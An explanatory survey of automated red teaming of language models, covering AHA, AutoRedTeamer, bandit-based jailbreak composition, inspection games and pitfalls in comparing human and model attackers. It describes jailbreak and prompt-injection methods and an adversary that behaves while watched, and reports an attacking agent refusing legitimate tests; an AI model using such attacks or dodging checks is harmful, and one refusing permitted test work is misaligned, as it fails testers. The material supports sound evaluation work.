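In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA hand more of the preparation to a language model. They gave a large model a goal in plain language, such as getting the target to write malware. The large model wrote specific examples of the goal, suggested ways to disguise the request and produced a scoring guide for the judge. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to write the attacks. The smaller model received a reward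 of 1 for a success, 0 for a readable attack that failed and −0.2 when the program couldn't extract an attack from its output.

Training raised the attacker's average success rate from about 34% to 85% on new test prompts for goals it had practised. On goals it had never seen, the rate rose only from about 21% to 29%. A language model applied the scoring guides for the familiar goals, while programs from garak, an open-source security scanner, judged the unfamiliar ones, so part of the gap between 85% and 29% may come from stricter or narrower scoring.

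For some unfamiliar goals, every attack failed because the large model had changed the goal while writing its examples. The attacker then pursued a different goal from the one the judge was checking for. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that people need to check the descriptions carefully. On average, successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse than those produced after training. Adding a reward for diversity helped in some runs and made others collapse.

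### Testing explanations instead of collecting attacks

Automated attackers usually store the attacks that worked. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, object that this doesn't record why those attacks worked. If a stored attack fails after an update, the tester can't tell whether the developer has fixed the weakness or the attack doesn't fit the new situation.

The AHA system stores explanations of why attacks work, which its developers call vulnerability concepts. Each concept includes the reason an attack works, the condition that makes it possible and an observation that would disprove the explanation. In one concept, the attack works because an agent accepts a claim of ownership in place of proof. The condition is that nothing else checks authorisation before a privileged action, and the explanation is wrong if the agent verifies ownership.

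AHA finds these concepts with a loop adapted from Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, in which an AI agent proposes ideas and tests them. A related system, Claudini, searches for attack algorithms. In AHA, a lead agent chooses a test case and a purpose for the next experiment, which can be to look for a new mechanism, explore one that has worked, try a confirmed one in another category, or retest a doubtful one. A second agent writes the hypothesis and the observation that would refute it before a third agent writes the attack. This order prevents the agents from inventing the explanation after seeing the result.

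The attack runs in a fresh, isolated copy of the target, and a judge decides whether it caused the harm. A fourth agent reads the record and labels the hypothesis as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. After every ten experiments, a fifth agent reviews the collection for gaps, weak hypotheses and attacks that only exploit the judge.

A concept enters the final collection after at least three confirmations, at least one of which must come from a successful attack. It must also satisfy

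(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

Three confirmations and one falsification give 4/6, or about 0.67, which is enough to include the concept. A second falsification lowers the figure to 4/7, or about 0.57, and the concept is excluded unless further tests support it. The rule prevents a single lucky success from being treated as a general claim about the target.

#### How the concepts did on new cases

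Mao and colleagues tested AHA on three benchmarks and two agent scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. Both scaffolds ran models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, so the results don't directly measure the security of Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models. After the search, the researchers froze the concepts and allowed one attack on each held-out case, without feedback. AutoRISE, the strongest competing search method on average, kept an attacking program instead of a set of explanations. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the attack succeeded, averaged over the scaffolds and models.

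| Benchmark | Held-out cases | AHA | AutoRISE | Attacks supplied with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 90 | 76% | 54% | 60% |
| AgentDyn | 56 | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| DTap | 98 | 42% | 38% | 43% |
| Average of the three | | 47% | 33% | 37% |

Mao and colleagues emphasise AHA's lead of 14 percentage points over AutoRISE. But the benchmarks' own attacks (last column) did better on average than any rival search method, and slightly better than AHA on DTap. An evaluator who already has a good set of attacks for a particular system might therefore gain much less than 14 points.

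AHA also used stronger language models, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most of the other methods generated attacks with Qwen 3.7 Max. When AHA used Qwen 3.7 Max to attack DeepSeek's model, it tied with the best rival on AgentHazard and won by one case on DTap. On AgentDyn it succeeded in 19 of 56 cases, compared with 13 for the best rival. The stronger models probably account for part of AHA's lead over the methods that used Qwen. They can't explain its lead over AutoRISE, which used the same models as AHA.

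Removing parts of AHA gives better evidence that the explanations help. Dropping the requirement to state what would refute a hypothesis lowered the average success rate on held-out cases by 13 points. In one setting, removing the reviewing agent lowered success during the search only from 74% to 72%, but lowered success on held-out cases by 18 points.

AHA made fewer attempts on the targets than any rival, with a total of 594 under Claude Code and 634 under Codex. These totals exclude its agents' work between attempts, so AHA wasn't necessarily cheaper to run.

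Mao and colleagues also used the explanations to write one patch for each family of concepts, such as an authorisation check before privileged actions, then repeated each family's attacks on AgentHazard. Success rates fell by 36 points on average. By the repair test described earlier, AHA probably identified real causes in most families. The patches worked much less well against fictional framing and false signs of trust, perhaps because AHA misidentified the cause or the researchers wrote a poor patch.

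The search produced 117 concepts, which fall into only eight families. The largest, claimed authorisation, appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of benchmark, scaffold and model. Each combination had its own search, so the 117 may include the same idea several times under different descriptions. AHA is good at turning a weakness into something reusable, but these figures don't establish that it found many weaknesses people hadn't thought of.

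The typical failure is an explanation that applies less generally than it seems to. For example, concepts from DTap succeeded in about 54% of AgentHazard cases but only 8% of AgentDyn cases. Another risk is that a language model decides whether each experiment confirmed the hypothesis. The benchmark's judge can establish that a file was leaked, but not why.

### What people still supply

AHA works independently only after people have set up its test environment. A specification for each benchmark sets what the attacker may edit, what it may read, how long an attack can be and what counts as harm. In AgentHazard, for example, an attack consists of three to seven messages of at most 600 characters each. The software will not run if anyone has changed the judge's instructions, and file permissions hide the held-out cases during the search.

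These preparations can change the result. In DTap, the judge checks the state of simulated business software, such as a customer database. When the target also had its usual general-purpose tools, it tended to use those or ask the user a question, leaving the database untouched. The judge would then have recorded a failed attack, as if the target had refused, and an automated attacker could not have detected that the score of zero was an artefact of the test. Mao and colleagues removed the extra tools to prevent this.

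For prompt injection, Mao and colleagues also gave every method, including AHA, examples from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. As with Gray Swan's Shade, some of AHA's successes may therefore depend on a human participant's idea.

| Design | Goals | Examples | Environments | Judges | Rules of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, one pass (Perez and colleagues) | A short prompt for each topic | None for the basic version | A chatbot without tools | A classifier trained on human-written conversations, or a text search | Each test case must contain a question |
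| Scaffold with revision (the test by Wallace and colleagues) | A rule for the target to break | None reported | Conversations with an empty slot, and the tool for querying the target | Programs that check the rule | The attacker can write only in the slot |
| Attacker trained by self-play (GPT-Red) | Harmful actions suited to each task | Optional, to steer the attacks | Existing training tasks, converted for attack | Programs, scoring guides and model judges | Limits on place, format and length, plus filters for cheating |
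| Attacker trained on plain-language goals (Padmakumar and colleagues) | A description of each goal | A model writes them | Single exchanges with a chatbot | A model writes the scoring guides; people supply the programs for unfamiliar goals | The output must contain a readable attack |
| Research agent (AHA) | The harmful outcome in each benchmark case | Arena attacks, for prompt injection | Benchmarks, isolated copies of the target and a held-out set | The benchmarks' own judges | Limits on what the attacker can edit, read and send |

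## Choosing which opportunities to attack

After people have set the goals and built the test environment, a person or a program still has to select attacks, which can involve two different decisions. A tester with a thousand attempts has to decide how to divide them among methods and targets, and loses little more than computing time when one fails. An adversary who expects a single failure to end the whole attack has to decide whether to act on an opportunity at all.

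### Dividing a budget of attempts

Suppose the firm testing its office assistant has 100 attempts. The false prerequisite has worked three times out of ten, and posing as the auditor has failed both times. Spending the other 88 attempts on the false prerequisite could miss a better attack, because two failures are weak evidence. An attack that works half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. The tester has to balance using the attack that has worked against learning more about the one that has barely been tried. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts.

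The choice gets harder as the list of options grows. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One, 2026) starts from a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics mined from the internet. An earlier method, WildTeaming, picks a request and some tactics at random and tells an attacking model to combine them. There are more than eight trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics, so a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

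Adaptive Instruction Composition replaces the random choice with a learned one. In each trial, a program draws 500 random combinations, and a small neural network predicts how likely each is to succeed. The program picks one, the attacking model turns it into a prompt, the target responds, and a safety classifier judges the result. The network then updates its predictions. Because its inputs are numerical representations of the texts' meaning, one success also raises its predictions for similar, untried combinations. The program excludes successful combinations from later trials.

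The program doesn't simply take the highest prediction. It uses a method called Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each combination from a normal distribution,

score ~ N(μ, σ²),

and picks the highest. Here μ is the network's prediction and σ² is its uncertainty, which is larger for combinations unlike those already tried. Suppose a familiar combination has a prediction of 30% with almost no uncertainty, while an unfamiliar one has a prediction of 20% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The unfamiliar one will get the higher score about a quarter of the time. A setting called λ scales the uncertainty, so a high value favours exploring and a low value favours exploiting what has worked.

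Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials of random combination, and 10,000 of each bandit setting, against each of three open-weight models. The table gives the number of successful attacks, with the number of different requests those attacks used in brackets.

| Target | Random combination | Bandit set to explore | Bandit set to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
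| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

The exploiting bandit had by far the highest success rates. Against Llama-3-70B, it succeeded almost three times as often as the exploring bandit but used fewer different requests, so it averaged more than four successes per request. Its successful attacks were also more alike in meaning. The exploring bandit's attacks were about as varied as the random ones but succeeded more often. A firm that wants examples for retraining a model on its worst weaknesses might prefer the exploiting bandit, but the exploring one would be better for finding out how many weaknesses the model has.

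Giving the attacking model three tactics per attack instead of one also increased the variety of requests that succeeded. The exploiting bandit's successes against Llama-3.3-70B fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but they covered 2,725 different requests, up from 1,900.

The counts of different tactics are harder to interpret. The exploring bandit used 1,414 tactics in its successes against Llama-3-70B, but Zymet and colleagues grouped the successful tactics by meaning and found only nine families, such as fictional framing and role-play. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* points out that these families match the categories already documented for the original collection. The bandit can only choose from tactics that people have already gathered, so it searches known kinds of attack more efficiently.

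Bandits that Zymet and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B also beat random combination on Llama-3-70B, without further training. The exploring bandit succeeded in 18% of trials and the exploiting one in 25%, compared with 9% for random combination. The exploring bandit trained on Llama-3-70B itself succeeded in only 16%, but that figure includes its early trials, before it had learned much.

They also tested the method on HarmBench, where it succeeded on every request against Mistral-7B and on 93% against Llama-3-70B. The best competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects strategies by trial and error, had published rates of 98% and 67%. The bandit had already trained for 10,000 trials on each target and could make up to 150 attempts per request. With that many attempts, even an attacker that selects badly could get a near-perfect score through repetition alone.

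### Leaving the choice to a language model

In *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses the attack. The system's library started with four attacks designed by people. A separate agent then read recent research and added eight more, two of which it devised itself. For each test case, the model consults a memory of similar past cases, the attacks used on them, and each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses. The memory also lists the attacks already applied to the current case, because the model can layer attacks. The model then chooses an attack and writes a justification.

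On 240 HarmBench requests, AutoRedTeamer succeeded 82% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Against GPT-4o it succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 76% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Its most impressive result was 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where no other automated search method got above 5%. But one expert-written jailbreak, which was in AutoRedTeamer's library from the start, succeeded 14% of the time against that model on its own, so about half of the result may come from a person's earlier work.

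Zhou and colleagues also tested how much attack selection contributed. Removing the memory lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points, and choosing attacks at random lowered it by 57. The model therefore chose much better than chance even without a record of past attempts, presumably because it had already learned something about which attacks suit which requests.

Random choice is a fairly weak baseline, though, because a tester could also find one good attack and use it every time. Zhou and colleagues took the ten most successful combinations from the memory and ran each on the whole benchmark. The best one, which joined the expert's jailbreak to an encoding attack, succeeded 83% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B, about the same as the full system. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the combination was the best of ten on the same requests. Still, against this target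 the selecting model was useful mainly for finding a good combination, which the tester could then have used every time.

Choosing attacks case by case may be more valuable when the defence changes, because a system with several attacks has alternatives when one stops working. AutoRedTeamer, which has twelve attacks, still succeeded on 39% of requests after Zhou and colleagues added the strongest of three defences to Llama-3.1-70B. The success rate of PAIR, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites one prompt, fell from 60% to 7%.

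Neither system was rewarded specifically for finding a new kind of attack, although a designer can add rewards for untried strategies. Failed attempts also took little computing time and had little consequence in both systems. A run of 10,000 trials with Adaptive Instruction Composition took between 70 and 120 hours of graphics-processor time, and no defender noticed the thousands of failures and locked the attacker out.

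### When failure is expensive

The theory of adversaries who must avoid failure comes from work on arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The other side knows this limit and can choose when to cheat. Mathematicians now call this an inspection game. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey its uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

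In the simplest version, which Avenhaus (2004) analyses in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a bus company decides whether to check a passenger's ticket, and the passenger decides whether to buy one. Suppose the fare is €3, each check costs the company €6, and a passenger caught without a ticket pays a €60 fine instead of the fare. In each cell, the company's payoff comes first and the passenger's second.

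| | Passenger pays | Passenger doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Company checks** | −3, −3 | 54, −60 |
| **Company doesn't check** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the company always checks, every passenger pays and the checks waste money. If it then stops checking, passengers stop paying and checking becomes worthwhile again. Each side can exploit a predictable choice by the other, so both have to mix their choices at random.

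To find the stable mixture, let *p* be the chance of a check. Paying costs a passenger €3, and not paying costs €60 × *p* on average. These costs are equal when *p* = 3/60, or 5%. Every passenger would pay if checks were more likely than that, and none would if they were less likely.

Let *q* be the share of passengers who pay. The company earns −3*q* + 54(1 − *q*) per passenger if it checks and 3*q* if it doesn't. These are equal when *q* = 0.9, so 10% of passengers ride without a ticket. At that point neither side can do better by changing its own mixture, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

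Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. The company's rate of checking is the fare divided by the fine, both of which are costs to the passenger. The rate of fare-dodging is the cost of a check divided by the fine, both of which matter to the company. If checks became cheaper, there would be less dodging, even though each passenger would face the same fare, fine and chance of being checked.

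A low attack rate in an evaluation may therefore be a response to the checks. A 10% rate of fare-dodging is weak evidence of how many passengers would dodge fares if the company dismissed its inspectors. Similarly, a modelled adversary that rarely attacks in a closely watched test could attack far more often in a system with fewer checks.

Real inspections don't always fit the model. Avenhaus reports that Munich's fares, fines and checks came close to the predicted relationship. At equilibrium, the fines should also have covered the cost of the checks, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that the checks weren't purely random and that passengers differ from one another more than the model assumes.

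#### How large an act to risk

An adversary may also choose between a large, conspicuous act and a small one. Suppose the adversary gains *g* from an undetected violation and loses *L* from a detected one. Avenhaus's condition for deterrence, put in these terms, is that the chance of detection must exceed

*g* / (*g* + *L*).

Suppose a small violation gains an adversary 1 point, a large one gains 9, and being caught loses 9. A 10% chance of detection is enough to deter the small violation, but deterring the large one takes at least a 50% chance. If the inspector catches large violations 60% of the time and small ones 5% of the time, an adversary who weighs these odds will attempt only the small one, with an average gain of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. An evaluator who tested only large violations would conclude that the inspections deter attacks. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection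 Arena faced a similar choice, because an attack that left a visible sign in the agent's reply usually didn't count.

A more sensitive inspector catches more violations but usually raises more false alarms, which hurt both sides in Avenhaus's model. The inspector's best policy in that model is to announce a credible false-alarm rate just high enough to make violation unattractive.

#### When to act

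In Dresher's game, the adversary can count the inspections as they happen. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) works out what each side should do, including in a simple case where detection ends the game without further penalty. If the adversary plans a single violation over ten weeks and the inspector has three inspections, the inspector should be equally likely to choose any set of three weeks. The adversary is then equally likely to act in any week and succeeds 70% of the time.

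The inspector can also commit publicly to a random schedule, without revealing which weeks it will choose. Von Stengel shows that, in a version of the game where detection does carry a penalty, the adversary then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. After the last inspection, it violates them whenever it would gain. The inspector does better than it would without the announcement, because the adversary no longer risks violations that end in detection. But a tester who watched only the weeks before the last inspection would see no violations.

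Security games apply the same idea of commitment to guarding several places. A defender with too few guards commits to a random patrol schedule, and an attacker who has studied it chooses where to attack. The places are rarely equally valuable. Avenhaus, discussing work on arms control, notes that inspectors have to put more effort where violations are most profitable, which is also where violations are concentrated. A tester who spreads attempts evenly over a system's weak points may therefore be modelling an attacker who doesn't look for the best one to attack.

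### Ten opportunities and two safety figures

The choice of which opportunities to attack can change a test result greatly. Suppose the office assistant gets ten opportunities, in random order, to extract the payroll file during a simulated month. An attempt would succeed 5% of the time on eight of them and 60% of the time on the other two. A failed attempt ends the run because the firm notices and locks the system down.

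An attacker that acts on the first opportunity has an 80% chance of meeting a poor one, where it succeeds 5% of the time, and a 20% chance of meeting a good one, where it succeeds 60% of the time. Its overall probability of success is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16. An attacker that recognises good opportunities and waits for one succeeds 60% of the time. The same assistant therefore has a failure rate of 16% or 60%, depending on whether the attacker waits for a good opportunity.

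Both figures are correct, but they apply to different adversaries. The 60% figure matters to the firm if its likely adversaries know the office well enough to recognise a good moment and can wait for one. The 16% figure is more realistic for a stranger who sends one email and moves on.

The figures also depend on when a run ends. If a run continued after a failed attack, an attacker that tried all ten opportunities would succeed at least once 89% of the time, and choosing between them would hardly matter. If only three of the ten came up before the run ended, an attacker that waited for a good one, and took the third if none appeared, would succeed about 34% of the time. An evaluator who shortens a simulated month to save money could therefore make a patient attacker look much weaker.

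A tester can estimate both the 16% and the 60% rates from one set of trials by attacking each opportunity many times in fresh copies of the system. The average over all ten opportunities gives the rate for an attacker that doesn't select, and the average over the best ones gives the rate for an attacker that does. With few trials, some opportunities will look good by luck, so the tester should use half the trials to identify the best ones and the other half to measure them.

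### A written rule or a model's judgement

The tester can model the patient attacker by writing a rule or by letting a language model judge each opportunity. A rule might tell the attacker to act only when the user has asked the assistant to send an attachment. Anyone can see from the rule why the attacker waited, and can run the test again with the same choices. If the result changes after an update, the tester can rule out a change in the selection rule as the reason. But the rule will miss any good opportunity its author didn't foresee. A language model can read the whole email thread and notice, for example, that the accountant is expecting a file today.

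A model can also be wrong about its chances. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to predict their success at tasks, including some where failure carried a penalty. Every model was overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. The models made roughly sensible decisions given their estimates, so their poor decisions came from the estimates. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Only some models became more realistic after failing.

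Earlier work was more encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic found that larger models gave accurate probabilities for multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Models trained to predict whether they would know an answer did so less reliably on new kinds of task. Attacking an unfamiliar system is probably closer to a new kind of task than to a multiple-choice question.

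Newer models still attempt too much. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models, including some from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, decided whether to solve or hand over each of 490 mathematics problems. They chose to solve more problems than they got right, and some chose to solve nearly all of them. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so the results for individual problems are noisy. None of these three studies involved attacks, so they give a reason to check an attacking model's judgement but don't show how bad it will be.

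In the ten-opportunity example, an attacker that considers every opportunity good will act on the first one and succeed 16% of the time. A tester couldn't distinguish it from an attacker that never tries to select among opportunities by the success rate alone. The assistant would look safer than it is because the attacker judges opportunities poorly.

To detect whether a model misjudges its chances, the tester should ask it for its chance of success before each opportunity, then make the attack in a fresh copy even if the model would have declined. Testing only the opportunities the model accepts would miss the good ones it turned down. The tester can then group similar predictions and compare each group with its actual success rate. Large errors show up quickly. If a prediction of 60% were right, ten fresh runs would produce two or fewer successes only about 1% of the time.

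The tester needs to check separately whether the probabilities are accurate and whether they rank the opportunities correctly. Suppose a model gives the two good opportunities a 90% chance of success and the eight poor ones 50%. Its average prediction is 58%, far above the true 16%. Yet if it acts only when its prediction is above 60%, it will choose only the good opportunities and succeed 60% of the time. With a threshold of 40%, it would always act on the first opportunity, good or poor.

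A single accuracy score can hide this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The overconfident model would score about 0.27. A forecaster that predicted 16% for every opportunity would score 0.13, even though its predictions wouldn't distinguish good opportunities from poor ones.

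## Setting equal terms for people and models

An evaluator comparing a skilled person with a capable model has to decide how to make the comparison fair. The winner can change depending on what the evaluator counts, how many resources each side may use and what information each side may see, even if neither side's attacks improve.

### What to count

A success rate can be a share of attempts, of test cases or of whole systems. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a success rate of about 85% for an automated test of Meta's Llama Scout that covered 68 goals with 674 attacks and 7,727 trials. The 85% could mean about 58 goals, 573 attacks or 6,568 trials. Reaching 85% of the goals would be much less impressive than succeeding in 85% of trials, because the attacker had more than 100 trials per goal.

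In an invented contest over the office assistant, a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts and makes 1,000, while a person succeeds on 10% and makes 20. If attempts are independent and each side's chance never changes, the chances of breaking the assistant at least once are

model: 1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

person: 1 − 0.90^20 ≈ 88%.

The person is ten times as successful per attempt, but the model is more likely to break the system.

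If an attempt by the person costs $10, mostly for working time, and an attempt by the model costs $2, mostly for running the assistant through a long simulated task, then a $200 budget buys 20 attempts from the person or 100 from the model. With those numbers of attempts, the person is ahead again.

| Measure | Model | Person | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 1% | 10% | Person |
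| At least one break, with 1,000 and 20 attempts | Over 99.9% | 88% | Model |
| At least one break for $200 | 63% | 88% | Person |
| Average cost per success | $200 | $100 | Person |

The last two rows depend on the prices. The model's attempts succeed a tenth as often, so its successes are cheaper only if each attempt costs less than a tenth of what the person's does. Attempts against a chatbot can easily be that cheap. *AMT-X* (2026) puts the cost of one automated conversation-based attack at about 7 cents, with more than two-thirds of that spent on the target's replies. At 7 cents per attempt, each success by the model in the example would cost about $7.

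The assumption that attempts are independent matters as much as the prices. As in CAISI's repeated attacks, some targets may hold no matter how often the model tries. If attacks always succeed on one system in 100 and never on the other 99, the average success rate is 1%, but a thousand attempts on each system would still break only one. The person's attempts probably aren't independent either, since people learn from failures.

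Published comparisons have given methods unequal numbers of attempts per test case. In one comparison, a jailbreak method that took 392 samples per test case scored 89%, against 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the older method had only one output per test case.

One very simple attack is to send each forbidden request unchanged 50 times, with the target's randomness turned up. In one study, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of requests to a Llama 2 model. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, although the two studies used different judges. An evaluator who gives an attacking model hundreds of attempts should therefore also send the plain request that many times, to see how much of the attacking model's success comes from repetition.

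### Attempts, hours or money

Nasr and colleagues tested the same defences with an automated search and a public contest, and they explain in an appendix why the results are hard to compare. One reason is that an attempt takes people and automated attackers different amounts of time. An automated attacker may need far more attempts to find its first break but still finish sooner, so counting attempts makes it look worse than it is. Counting hours puts people at a disadvantage instead, because they write slowly, even though they may waste fewer attempts.

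Some researchers give both sides the same number of queries. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and reported 47 validated weaknesses for their program and 12 for manual experts. Equal query counts make sense if the target's owner would notice or block a large number of messages. But a firm can't tell from this comparison which attacker to pay for, because an expert may spend an hour on a query that a program writes in seconds.

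According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), instructions have given human testers between 30 minutes and two weeks, while automated attackers usually have a maximum number of prompts, rounds or queries. PAIR, for example, stops at 20 queries. Organisers limit people mainly to make a test consistent and fair, and limit programs to save computing costs. An evaluator who compares a human result from one study with an automated result from another is therefore comparing attacks made under limits that nobody meant to be equal.

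Money is the obvious common unit, but the cost of human work is often a guess. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports a test on a practice computer network in which Claude Opus 4.8, working in a scaffold, produced 31 confirmed findings for $112.40. The paper estimates that a junior tester would need 8 to 16 hours for similar coverage, costing $1,200 to $2,400. No tester did the work for this comparison, which the paper calls illustrative. It also acknowledges that a network built to be vulnerable makes the automated tools look better. The full cost would include building the scaffold, checking its findings, and any special training for the attacking model.

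The size of the budget can matter as well as its unit. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) compares attack policies under five budgets on networks that contain decoy machines. With the smallest budgets, the amount needed to get into any machine mattered more than how well a policy chose its targets. Better target selection helped only with larger budgets. The study also measures the smallest budget needed for one, two or three confirmed successes, which would be useful to measure for people and models too.

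Extra attempts may also stop helping. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search 800 queries per scenario, but it usually made little further progress after 100 to 200. The winner at 50 queries could easily differ from the winner at 800, so the evaluator should record when each success happened and compare the two sides at several query limits.

### Knowledge of the defence and access to replies

Knowing how a defence works can make an attack more successful. Nasr and colleagues tested this on MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time with a dummy request and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. Their search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about MELON, and in 95% with access to its paper and implementation.

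People in the accompanying contest had no such help. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defence might be present, but participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live. When the automated search attacked a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which participants who didn't know about the filter presumably lacked. Because each side had some advantages, it is hard to say how much of a difference in results came from skill.

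Access to the target's replies can by itself determine the result of a comparison. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red teamers when it had to submit an attack without testing it, and better when it could query the target first. The human attacks came from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where participants could read the agent's responses and revise their attacks. A comparison of attacking skill should give GPT-5.5 the same access, ideally with the same number of queries.

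The firm's likely adversary is the best guide to how much access the evaluator should give both people and models. A stranger who emails the office assistant sees only what it sends back, if anything. If strangers are the main worry, neither side should see the assistant's reasoning or the probability of each reply. A firm worried about a former employee might give both sides a description of the defence. Giving both sides full access is reasonable when the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible, but the resulting success rates will exaggerate what a stranger could do.

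### Which people and which model

Nasr and colleagues also warn that an open contest attracts everyone from experts to beginners, along with people who spam the submission form, perhaps with a script. The average submission may therefore be a poor measure of what a skilled attacker could do.

The contest included pairs of challenges with the same task, one protected by a defence and one not. For five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard was added. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter only blocks suspicious text, so it probably didn't help the attackers. More likely, stronger participants attempted the protected version, or people reused attacks that had already worked on the unprotected one.

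The prizes may also have distorted the success rates. The organisers rewarded the shortest successful attack, so participants who had already broken the agent had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each version that failed lowered the success rate.

Pooling everyone's results avoids some of these problems but can give people many more attempts than the model. In one comparison, Nasr and colleagues treated the crowd as a single attacker that succeeded if any participant did. They compared up to several hundred people with a single run of the search, and they believe several independent runs would have done significantly better. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, one beat the search and two lost to it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the evaluator compares the search with the crowd, its best member or a typical participant.

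Comparisons should describe the automated side as carefully as the human side. In the practice-network test, Claude Opus 4.8 had 31 confirmed findings with the scaffold and 18 without it, and each finding cost more than twice as much without it. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports research by the security company Lasso that also found the scaffold could matter as much as the model. A model's loss in a crude scaffold is therefore weak evidence that people are better attackers, just as a win over hurried crowd workers is weak evidence that the model would beat a specialist.

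### False successes

A false success is an attack that the test counts as a break when it isn't one. This can happen when the judge is wrong, the test case is ambiguous, or the attacker has broken the rules of access.

Judge errors distort results most for the side that makes the most attempts. Suppose the judge in the earlier example wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes and never misses a real success. The model's 1,000 attempts will produce about 10 real successes and 20 false ones, so two-thirds of its apparent successes are false. The person's 20 attempts will produce about two real successes and most likely no false ones. Even if all 1,000 of the model's attempts failed, it would almost certainly appear to have broken the system.

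Evaluations often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the method that had looked best in one comparison became the worst once the results were adjusted for how often flagged outputs were really harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each test case instead of stopping at the first.

A judge can also be biased towards one author's style of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks containing strings of nonsense may confuse the target into giving replies that judges wrongly label harmful. If a program writes such attacks and people don't, the judge will inflate the program's success rate more. The evaluator can detect this by having a person read a sample of flagged replies from each side and comparing the judge's error rates.

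An attack's "success" on an ambiguous test case is no cause for concern. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that a jailbreak study had used to test a ban on political activities. Answering would clearly have broken the ban in only one case, and two requests were plainly harmless. GPT-Red's request for a reply in Chinese was a similar case, because a program mistook the Chinese for forbidden symbols. A useful check is to send the target the plain request without any attack. If the target complies and nobody can name the harm, the case should not count for either people or models.

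Attackers can also win by changing something that a real adversary couldn't. In GPT-Red's training, Wallace and colleagues specify for each environment what the attacker controls and what counts as success. The system inserts the attack only in the permitted place. Programs and model judges then reject the attack if, for example, it is too long or isn't in the format the tool normally returns. When the attacker replaces an image, the new image must keep the information needed for the user's task. An invalid attack gets no reward, even if the target obeys it.

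The researchers consider these checks highly effective, but they judged this qualitatively, so an evaluator who copies the method should still inspect some accepted attacks by hand. The same checks should apply to attacks designed by people. Violations are fairly easy to find if the logs record every file or message the attacker changed.

Individual grading mistakes matter most when successes are rare. When OpenAI reran human-written attacks from the Arena on GPT-5.6, the only recorded success turned out on inspection to be a grading error.

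### False failures

A false failure makes the target look safer than it is, and an automated attacker can produce one when its model refuses the job. A researcher at Dreadnode, the security company behind the Llama Scout test, says in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the company's agent sometimes refused legitimate tests because the underlying model classified the goal as harmful. Dreadnode therefore used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 both to attack and to judge the results, which avoided the refusals. A different judge would have been better, because a model may overrate its own attacks.

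A defence can also make a test case impossible by accident. One filter that Nasr and colleagues tested misclassified the secret as an attack and deleted it, so the attacker had nothing to steal. They excluded those cases, which would otherwise have counted as successes for the defence.

Most false failures are easy to recognise if the evaluator keeps the full record of each run:

| Cause | What the logs contain | What to do |
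|---|---|---|
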